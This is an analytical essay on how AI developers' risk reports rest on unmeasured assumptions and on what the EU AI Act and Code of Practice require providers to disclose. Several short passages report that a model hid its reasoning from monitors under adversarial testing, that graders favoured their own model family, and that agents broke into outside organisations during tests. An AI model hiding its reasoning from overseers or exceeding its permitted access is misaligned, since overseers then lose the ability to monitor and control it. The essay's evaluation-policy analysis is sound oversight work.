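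*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combined public records of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks to examine whether others could repeat the tests. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Where developers and outside parties had both reported a result, outside parties supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied 0.0%. For the typical benchmark, the available documentation covered 10.7% of the items that Ghosh and colleagues looked for.

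Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. The benchmarks that several organisations choose to run may not be typical, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about scores that nobody has repeated.

On the project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* gives a lower figure, with 78% of results leaving at least one applicable setup item undisclosed. The missing items are most often the maximum output length or the settings that control how a model chooses its words. The site draws on a larger collection and may count different items, so the gap between 96.5% and 78% is not evidence that reporting has improved.

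These figures cover ordinary benchmarks as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, and they concern evaluation settings rather than assumptions about attackers. They still matter for any risk claim that uses a published score. If a report omits how long a model could work on a task, readers cannot judge whether the score shows the model's full ability. The score then looks like a pure measurement but depends on an unstated assumption about elicitation.

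EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* recommends treating an undisclosed detail as a claim that the reporter chose not to make. This is a sound way to read reports because it stops readers from filling gaps with favourable guesses, but it is less reliable as an explanation of why the detail is missing. One expert told Staufer and colleagues that report writers omit information about evaluators partly because they lack time, or because they think the technical details are enough.

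### Risk claims in documents from 2026

Recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI contain many more test results than the reports in the 2025 survey, but their main claims still combine measurements with unmeasured inputs.

| Claim | Measured | Used as a proxy for | Extrapolated to | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 adds no new concern about alignment | Capability scores and behaviour in tests | Behaviour in real use | Situations the tests did not include | The earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5 was sound |
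| AI has not produced a sustained doubling of Anthropic's progress (Claude Opus 5.5) | Internal measures of the company's work | The pace of progress | Nothing, if the claim covers only the period measured | How fast work would have gone without AI |
| GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical cyber threshold | Scores on cyber tests | Attacks on real systems | "Many" well-protected systems, beyond those tested | The attacker has the right tools and access |
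| GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions | Violations in tests | Violations in real use | Situations the tests did not include | Testers notice violations equally well in both models |

In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. The company had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). It found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

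Such a comparison saves work, and differences between two models are often easier to measure than the absolute risk of either. But the newer claim also depends on every unmeasured input behind the older one. If the tests missed a dangerous tendency in Fable 5, similar tests would probably miss the same tendency in Opus 5.

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" shortly before. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. This explanation is useful because it gives the evidence for the change and its direction. But unless a company defines its labels numerically, readers cannot tell how much added uncertainty it takes to change a rating.

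The change also shows why a report that relies on comparison with an older assessment should identify that assessment and state which findings would reopen it. Under STREAM, only information in the model report itself counts, so a link to the older report would not be enough.

The Opus 5.5 card's claim about the pace of research depends on an estimate of what Anthropic's staff would have achieved without AI. A full entry would give a range for that estimate and show whether any value in the range implies that the pace had doubled.

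Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how much of its AI research is led by AI. The resulting share is partly an assumed value, because it depends on the models' judgements as well as on measured records of the work. The share is also a proxy if someone uses it as evidence that research is speeding up, because AI could lead many projects without making them faster.

STREAM's criteria for automated graders suggest that reports should disclose which model made such ratings, what instructions it had, and how closely it agreed with human raters on the same cases. The comparison with human raters is important because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, researchers have found automated graders that recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. If Claude's ratings overstated its contribution, Anthropic would overestimate AI's role, which would be a cautious error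 in a risk report, but if they understated it, the company could miss a real acceleration.

A threshold can also contain an assumption. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi criticises a change to Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help attackers. It now covers only models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" of the kind held by world-leading specialists. Thezvi argues that this assumes attackers need such expertise and that nothing else holds them back. He also objects that Anthropic calls the change a revision in its safety policy but a clarification in the system card.

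The narrower threshold focuses on the right capability if scarce expertise is what stops attackers, but a model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold if attackers could succeed with many smaller kinds of help. A developer that changes a threshold can assess the model under both the old and new wording so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the disputed assumption.

### OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra

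OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, explains that meeting the Critical threshold means Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without human direction at each stage.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives two of Astra's scores, 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A perfect score shows that a model can do everything in a test, but not how much more it can do. The ExploitGym score is below the maximum, but it measures the share of test tasks Astra completed, not the share of real systems it could break into.

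The condition about tools and access is reasonable in a statement about capability, because some attackers will have both. To estimate the risk, however, a developer would also need to know how many attackers have them.

Android Central reports that OpenAI's Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI emphasised that its findings came largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers pushed the model to evade monitoring. This disclosure is helpful because the model may hide its reasoning less often in ordinary use, so the rate in these tests is a poor proxy for normal behaviour but a better one for what could happen under deliberate pressure.

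OpenAI also said that it had found no evidence of Astra concealing its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text. This is weak evidence that no concealment occurred if OpenAI's checks would rarely detect it. A developer could estimate the detection rate by training a model to hide messages this way and counting how many the checks find. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that do not rely solely on reading a model's reasoning.

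In OpenAI's broader evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A lower violation rate does not necessarily mean less risk, because a more capable model could do more damage each time. A report that infers risk from the violation rate therefore needs an estimate of harm per violation.

Many reports would benefit from a dated changelog like the one in the Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026). In the entry for 22 September, OpenAI records that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the appendix. On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent is a new context of use, one of the changes that Staufer and colleagues suggest could make an evaluation obsolete. Readers can learn of such a change from the changelog. If the card also stated what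 would overturn its earlier results, they would know whether those results still apply.

### Treating a threshold as reached

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence without giving a probability, so it could apply to a model with a 10% chance of having the capability or one with a 90% chance. That difference may not matter for a decision about protections. A developer that treats a threshold as reached whenever it cannot rule it out will apply more protection when evidence is weak, while one that waits for proof will apply less. Anthropic took the more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4, applying stronger protections without having shown that the model needed them.

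A developer still has to define what it means to rule out a dangerous capability. Suppose the chance that the model has the capability must be below 5%. In the invented example of a proxy test, a failure lowered that chance to 1.4% if almost all dangerous models would pass, but only to 12% if half of them would. The failed test therefore rules out the capability only under the first assumption. A report that states only "the model failed the test, so we rule the capability out" omits the assumed pass rate on which that conclusion depends.

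This caution has drawbacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse or unauthorised behaviour, and could slow, pause or stop tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. If a model does not have the dangerous capability, these interruptions serve no purpose, so a developer has reason to keep testing after it has added protections.

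Further evaluations of Astra settled the question in 25 days, when OpenAI reported that the model met the threshold. In other cases, a company may see little commercial reason to continue testing once the protections are in place. Readers would then never learn how close the model came to the threshold, and forecasters would lose a data point for predicting later models. To avoid this, a developer can state what further evidence it is seeking and when it expects to conclude.

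A developer that treats a threshold as reached no longer has to show that the model lacks the capability, but it does have to show that its protections work, which is also uncertain. For Astra, these protections include access controls and monitoring. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers first access to advanced cyber work, then expand access to more defenders. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well OpenAI screens the testers and how reliably its monitoring stops unauthorised actions. Reports should disclose these inputs as fully as the ones they replace.

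### What developers can reasonably withhold

Publishing some details would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues' examples are detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, critical parts of an attack, and little-known properties of specific pathogens. A full account of a successful jailbreak would let others copy it. Once test questions are public, developers may train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, so ISED recommends keeping a large part of a test set private.

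Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of its research. Outsiders find this reason harder to judge than a safety risk, because the company that knows the secret's value also benefits from keeping it.

Neither reason justifies withholding everything about an input. If the justification in the model entry for the success rate described how the model helps an attacker avoid detection, it might include dangerous details. The developer could remove those details and still publish the value, its range and its switching value. Even a heavily redacted test question can be informative. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which the question and sample answer are mostly blacked out, but readers still learn the type of task, the length of the missing parts and that the question is about average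 difficulty for the test.

One solution is to write different versions of a report for different readers. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need full details of a weakness to fix it. If a dataset is dangerous, the public version could describe how evaluators created and validated it and include some harmless synthetic examples, while a trusted body examines the actual questions.

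Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for withholding details from the public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. To be useful, the statement should do more than confirm that the third party received the data. It should specify which inputs the third party examined, whether that party agrees with their values, and whether the withheld details would change the conclusion.

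A public summary can also be more reassuring than the full version, for instance by giving the median of seven experts' estimates and omitting the two experts who disagreed. The third party should therefore read both versions and check that they support the same conclusion with the same confidence. An authority can do this only if it receives the full version and has staff who can assess it.

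## What EU rules require a provider to disclose and justify

In the European Union, that authority is the AI Office. The information it receives depends on two texts. The AI Act is a law that applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, while the Code of Practice applies only to companies that sign it. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

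### The Act and the Code

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that come with the most advanced capabilities. Providers of these models have extra duties: they must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity (Farrell and Emborg, 2024, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). The Article does not specify what a risk estimate should look like or which assumptions a provider must disclose.

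The Code supplies that detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Its duties on risk are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, xAI has signed only this chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

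A provider that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show this in another way. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the European Commission assesses these alternatives, so its standards matter to non-signatories too. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties in that chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

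However, following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the chapter's stated objectives. The AI Office could therefore accept that a provider had completed every step and still find that the provider had failed to assess a serious risk. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

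### Proxy evaluations and external validity

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". Its examples of methods include uplift studies, simulations and "proxy evaluations for classified materials". Such proxies must meet the same standard of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as all other evaluations in a full risk assessment, and the Code sets no special conditions for them.

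Samwald and colleagues define an evaluation as externally valid if it is "suitably calibrated" for its results to serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. The Code thus treats every evaluation as a proxy measurement. A provider may show external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how varied it is. The UK AI Security Institute provides this kind of documentation when it lists the differences between its Zero Energy range and a real company network.

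A list of differences does not show how much each one changes the result. Calibration in the ordinary sense would require comparing test scores with outcomes, which hardly anyone has done for dangerous capabilities. The Code offers documentation only as an example of how to show external validity, so the AI Office could ask for more. But a provider could argue that documentation is all the current state of the art allows.

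The definition also covers only the model's behaviour. A chemistry test might accurately predict what a model will tell users after release without showing whether any of them could make a weapon with the advice. The risk model and the risk estimate cover that step from behaviour to harm, and the Code has no equivalent of external validity for them.

Signatories must give the AI Office their Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws that apply to them require redactions. A provider might therefore have to remove the comparison between the public problem and the classified one, leaving only the score on the public problem. The AI Office would then have to rely on the judgement of another government, or of whoever made the comparison.

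The rules on model elicitation also rely on an assumption. Appendix 3.2 requires providers to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in their risk scenario could, and to match the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to have. The provider decides how skilled and well-funded those attackers are. For model theft, by contrast, the Code defines a non-state outside attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. These figures are also assumed, but they are public and the same for all signatories.

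### Forecasts of the next risk tier

Besides a Model Report for each model, signatories write a Safety and Security Framework that describes how they manage systemic risk in general. For most risks, the Framework must divide models into tiers, which the signatory defines mainly by capability. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must justify it, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

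This is the Code's most explicit rule on extrapolated values. For instance, a provider that used METR's time horizons would have to disclose which period it used to fit the growth rate, since that choice alone moved the forecast in the earlier example by 13 months. The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that providers should extrapolate from current adoption rates and development trends when identifying risks. They cite the precautionary principle, so missing data is not a good reason to leave out a future risk.

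Providers may take into account aggregate forecasts, which combine estimates from several companies. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed how to produce them. CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered merging companies' estimates into an overall industry view. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* does not list forecasts among the topics of the next meeting, on 17 July.

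Combining the companies' forecasts could average out some of their errors and let a company contribute without publishing its own plans. But each company defines its own tiers, so two forecasts of "the next cyber tier" may concern different capabilities. The combined forecasts would need a common target, such as a particular score on a named test.

It would also have to be clear what the aggregate estimates. Suppose three companies put their chances of crossing such a target within six months at 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is 30%. But an authority preparing for the first such model needs the chance that at least one company crosses the target, which is at least 60%, and about 71% if the three outcomes are independent. The company with the 60% chance also could not use the average as its own forecast, because Measure 1.1 calls for that company's estimate of when it expects to have the model.

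### Risk estimates and the assumptions behind them

Measure 3.4 requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. The estimate can be quantitative, qualitative or both. The Code's examples range from the single word "moderate" to a matrix that combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. In the invented cyberattack example, a provider could report either expected damage of $7.2 million a year or "moderate" risk. If it reports "moderate", the AI Office will see the 8% success rate behind the estimate only if the Model Report states it elsewhere.

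Under Measure 7.3, providers must explain "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" and how it would be integrated into AI systems, such as an assumption that most people will use the model through a monitored chat service. Providers must also justify their risk estimates, describe the results of their risk modelling and report all relevant evaluation results. No separate item requires them to list the assumptions behind each estimate. The next table applies the six levels of disclosure from the previous section to what the Code expressly requires.

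| Level | Forecast of the next risk tier | Risk estimate for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Underlying assumptions | Assumptions about use and integration |
| Source | Not mentioned | How the provider ran and scored its evaluations, but nothing on values from experts |
| Justification | Required | Required for the estimate as a whole |
| Range | Uncertainties | Uncertainties about use and integration |
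| Effect | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though details of the safety margin may show it |
| Overturning condition | Not mentioned | Required for the conclusion that the risk is acceptable |

The gap is smaller than the table suggests, because Measure 7.3 begins with a general duty to describe the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". How far this duty extends to unmeasured inputs is open to interpretation. The European Commission has published one detailed interpretation of part of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule, and the same three steps can be applied to Measure 7.3.

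The ordinary meaning favours disclosure, because a reader cannot understand an estimate of $7.2 million without knowing that it assumes an 8% success rate. The Code's glossary also defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, so the duty is not limited to the items under Measure 7.3.

The surrounding text is less clear. The drafters expressly named assumptions for timelines and for use, which suggests they could have done the same for risk estimates if they had wanted to. Measure 10.1 also requires providers to keep records of key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and to give these records to the AI Office on request. A provider could argue that such details belong in those records. The recitals partly support this argument by making the level of detail proportionate to the risk.

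The purpose of the rule again supports disclosure, because the Model Report is meant to let the AI Office assess whether the provider has judged its risks properly. The most convincing reading is that a provider must disclose any assumption that could change the conclusion, but can keep minor ones in its records. In the cyberattack example, the provider would have to disclose the success rate, the damage per attack, and probably the two specialists' dissent.

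This reading has no official confirmation. The Commission does not appear to have published comparable interpretations of the measures on risk estimates, acceptance or documentation. Even if the Commission adopted this reading, the Code would not specify a format, so a provider could still scatter its assumptions over hundreds of pages.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that a provider's decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing all shape its safety claims, yet nothing requires the provider to disclose them as decisions. She slightly overstates this for signatories, who must keep records under Measure 10.1. But the AI Office has to request those records, and it may not know that a particular choice was important. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without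 telling providers how to make them.

The public learns much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office itself may receive most of the test results late. If it considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, as long as the provider immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

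### When a justification stops holding

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would no longer hold. The Code ties these overturning conditions to a duty to act.

Under Measure 7.6, providers must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds include the occurrence of a condition the provider listed, serious incidents, a material change in the model's capabilities or use, and developments that materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations.

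Suppose a provider has argued that its model cannot help novices in the laboratory because it scores badly on written biology questions. If a new trial then shows that models with equally low scores do help novices, the test was a poor proxy, and the provider would have to update the report even though the model and its scores have not changed.

The duty is more useful when the provider words its conditions precisely. A provider that writes "if the model breaks into a defended test network in more than one run in ten" has committed to something that others can check, while one that writes "if significant new evidence emerges" can decide later what counts as significant. The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable but does not require this of the conditions.

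Providers should complete an update within a "reasonable amount of time", or before release if they are deliberately changing the model. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. A regular deadline helps with assumptions that go out of date gradually, such as an estimate of the number of attackers, because no single event would trigger an update.

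### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

Signatories to the Code may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code sets no common limit on risk. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory describes its own criteria and justifies why meeting them would keep each risk, and the overall risk, at an acceptable level.

The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Providers must define them in terms of capabilities but may add other measures, including risk estimates. A provider can therefore measure whether the model has reached a tier, but it still has to argue that a model below the tier poses an acceptable risk. The provider makes its assumptions about attackers, defences and damage in that argument.

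The provider then applies a safety margin, which must take account of possible errors and changes in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past;
- the safeguards, which people may circumvent or switch off.

In an invented example, a tier begins at 50% on a set of cyber tasks, and the model scores 30%. The provider expects that better elicitation could multiply the score by 1.3 and that updates over the next six months could multiply it by another 1.2. The adjusted score is about 47%, just below the tier. With an elicitation factor of 1.4, it would be slightly over 50%. The score reaches the tier at a factor of about 1.39 (the switching value), so the conclusion depends on an assumed value inside the safety margin. Measure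 7.2 requires "details of the safety margins", which should include the elicitation factor and its source.

The reference to past accuracy gives providers a way to check such factors. A provider can record how much its earlier models' scores rose on retesting with better tools. Some of the rise may come from updates to the model, as may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview on the Cooling Tower range, so the provider would have to separate the effect of updates from that of elicitation.

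A short record gives limited protection. If a company has five past assessments and the next one is comparable, there is a one-in-six chance that its error will be larger than any of the five. With 19 past assessments, the chance is one in 20. Few companies have that many comparable assessments, and newer models may differ from older ones in ways that affect how easy it is to elicit their capabilities.

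The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Its glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best. If every provider used a narrow margin, each could cite the others to show that its own was best practice. The state of the art is a stricter standard because it includes research and governance beyond what providers already do. However, researchers have not agreed on how wide a margin should be.

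The word therefore leaves at least three things open: what probability of the true risk exceeding the limit is acceptable, how much evidence a provider needs to justify the size of its margin, and how a margin would work for a qualitative estimate. For example, it is hard to say how far a "moderate" risk should be from a limit of "high". Lawyers at Latham & Watkins also note that the Code leaves some questions unanswered and gives providers leeway in how they implement it. This flexibility has advantages, since a fixed margin might be too wide for one risk and too narrow for another, and could quickly become outdated.

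GovAI describes the problems this discretion causes for evaluations of biological risks. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. Most evaluations also focus on ordinary public use and less consistently cover trusted access programmes, which place fewer restrictions on selected users. A provider's assumption about how its model will be used may not hold for these users, even if it is right for the public version.

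The AI Office has started to narrow the discretion in one area, the "marginal-risk" clauses in some company frameworks. These clauses let a company consider advancing its capabilities when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE Project, the AI Office emphasised at the July 2026 taskforce meeting that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The German trade-press article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the AI Office's report on the meeting, published on 3 August, attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure to their use.

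These requirements make sense because a marginal-risk argument needs more unmeasured inputs than an ordinary one. The company has to estimate how dangerous the competitor's model is, usually without access to a version without safeguards, and how much harm its own model would add. If it overestimates the danger of the competitor's model, it will underestimate the harm its own model adds.

### Models that count as similarly safe

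The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A provider that relies on this rule does not need independent external evaluators for the new model. It can also skip the published summary and, if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the six-monthly update. It must still identify the model's risks and justify in the Model Report why the rule applies. Light benchmarks therefore help replace parts of a full assessment, especially the external evaluation, but not all of it.

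To serve as a reference, a model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, though it need not have approved it. Models on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without the Code's assessment. In either case, the provider must have enough information about the reference model and must have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

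The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard small increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models could be reasonably foreseen to materially increase the risk, and the provider has no other reason to believe that the risk has risen.

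The benchmark condition is meant to rule out an increase in danger. It works only if a materially more dangerous model would score higher on at least one of the benchmarks. A model that had become better at hiding its intentions, for example, might not score higher on any of them. Equal scores are also weak evidence when both models are close to the maximum, as happened with early cyber tests.

Chance alone can also separate the scores of two models by up to about 11 percentage points, at 95% confidence, if each answers 100 questions and gets about 80% right. A provider would need about 2,800 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. It would need fewer if both models answered the same questions, because some of the variation would cancel out.

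A strict test would be impractical, though. An equally capable model has roughly an even chance of scoring no higher than the reference on one benchmark, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all of ten independent ones. The provider therefore needs to tolerate scores slightly above the reference, but the more it tolerates, the more real improvements it will miss. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for missing information about the reference model. For this rule, a wide margin should mean requiring scores clearly below the reference. The Code does not explain how to reconcile this margin with the tolerance.

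Small increases could also accumulate. If each new model scored 2% higher than the one before and became the reference for the next, the tenth new model would score about 22% higher than the original. Requiring a reference model to complete the full assessment should prevent this, but the text is unclear about whether a model that relied on the reduced duties meets that requirement. Comparing every new model with the original reference would avoid the problem.

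If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The rule thus accounts for the way a mistake about one model can affect others. Six months is a long time at the current pace of development, but the provider must act sooner if it finds that the newer model's risks are unacceptable.

### Estimates of computing power and energy

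The Act also uses training compute as a proxy for capability to decide which models face these duties. It presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Providers often have to estimate this number, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines allow for an error margin in the estimate.

Suppose a company trained a model on 5,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip could perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the company assumes that they ran at 35% of full speed, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. If it assumes 40%, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The total reaches the threshold at about 39%, the switching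 value.

With an illustrative error margin of 30% either way, the lower estimate means the true total could be between 6.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.18 × 10²⁵. An error well inside that margin could therefore put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. This hardly matters for the largest models, which are far above the threshold, but a company just below it should report the assumed speed and the switching value along with the total.

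A different chapter of the Code, on transparency, covers energy use. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the chapter's standard form for documenting models includes the computing power and energy used. A company that rents computers may not know how much electricity they consumed, and may have to estimate it from the computing power used. If it cannot estimate this because a supplier has not provided essential data, it must state what kind of information is missing.

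A provider therefore has to identify which energy data are missing, whereas the Code does not expressly require this for the number of attackers or their chance of success. Identifying the missing data does not supply them, though. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho encouraged the Commission on 8 October to fulfil the Act's aims for these data, as she closed an inquiry into the energy consumption of general-purpose models.

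## How authorities check a report and respond to gaps

A Model Report can follow the Code and still rely on a poor assumption. Suppose the provider in the invented cyberattack example rates its model's risk as "moderate". Its report estimates that 8% of attempted attacks succeed and attributes the figure to "expert judgement". The report omits that two of the seven specialists gave 12% and 15%, both above the 11% at which the provider would not have released the model.

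The AI Act gives the European Commission several powers to check such a report, and the AI Office uses them on its behalf.

### From a conversation to a fine

| Step | What the Commission can do | What could reveal the poor success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Ask questions that the provider may decline to answer | A question about the source of the 8%, or a higher figure in another provider's report |
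| Request for information (Article 91) | Require documents and answers | The seven estimates in the provider's records |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | Better results at cyberattacks than the specialists had seen |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The provider's argument that no further safeguards are necessary |
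| Fine (Article 101) | Penalise an intentional or negligent breach | The provider's reply to the Commission's preliminary findings |

The AI Office can compare providers' assumptions in an informal dialogue, but this is hard if each provider uses its own format and defines an "attempt" differently. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) urged the AI Office to publish, before enforcement began, a common template covering topics such as elicitation methods, evaluators' access and known limitations. The template concerns evaluations, so it would not by itself have made providers report a success rate for attacks.

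A request under Article 91 is binding. It must specify the information required, set a deadline and, according to Mondaq, warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. What the provider has to reveal depends largely on the wording of the request. If the AI Office asks for "the method behind your risk estimate", the provider can truthfully reply that it took the median of seven expert opinions. A request for each expert's estimate and the success rate at which the decision would change will expose the problem, but the AI Office must already suspect that the success rate matters to ask for it.

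The AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, either because the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* presents the rules on how providers must grant this access and how the Commission selects independent experts. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026.

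An evaluation can check some unmeasured inputs much better than others. If the AI Office reran a proxy test with more computing time, it might find that the provider's elicitation was weak. It could also set longer tasks to replace an extrapolated value with a measured one. But testing the model can't show how many attackers there will be next year or how often they will succeed. An evaluation could show only that the specialists behind the 8% figure had based their estimates on test scores that were too low.

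Article 93 allows the Commission to require measures that reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A disagreement over one expert estimate would hardly be enough. The provider may also offer commitments, such as closer monitoring of users, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. Such commitments might reduce the risk without settling whether 8% was a reasonable assumption. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year.

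The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act's duties, giving a misleading answer to a request, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure.

A hidden weakness is easier to penalize on these grounds than a disclosed one. If the AI Office asks for all the estimates and the provider leaves out the two highest, the Commission can fine the provider for an incomplete answer without deciding whether 8% was reasonable. If the provider disclosed them from the start, the Commission has to show that the risk assessment itself fell short of Article 55. But the disclosure would help the Commission prove negligence, since the provider could not claim to be unaware of the doubt.

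### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq, although Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, dates the security requests to 24 August. One set covered model safety and security, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release, while the other covered copyright and summaries of training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the number of copyright requests at more than 30.

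The AI Office sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work along with the requests. The office can compare their answers with this guidance, but external evaluators usually test models and would not necessarily examine a provider's assumptions about attackers.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about incidents in which their agents broke into outside organisations during tests, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. This is the closest the AI Office is known to have come to judging a gap in a provider's disclosures. However, the finding comes from a news report, which does not indicate that the AI Office was judging an assumption in a Model Report.

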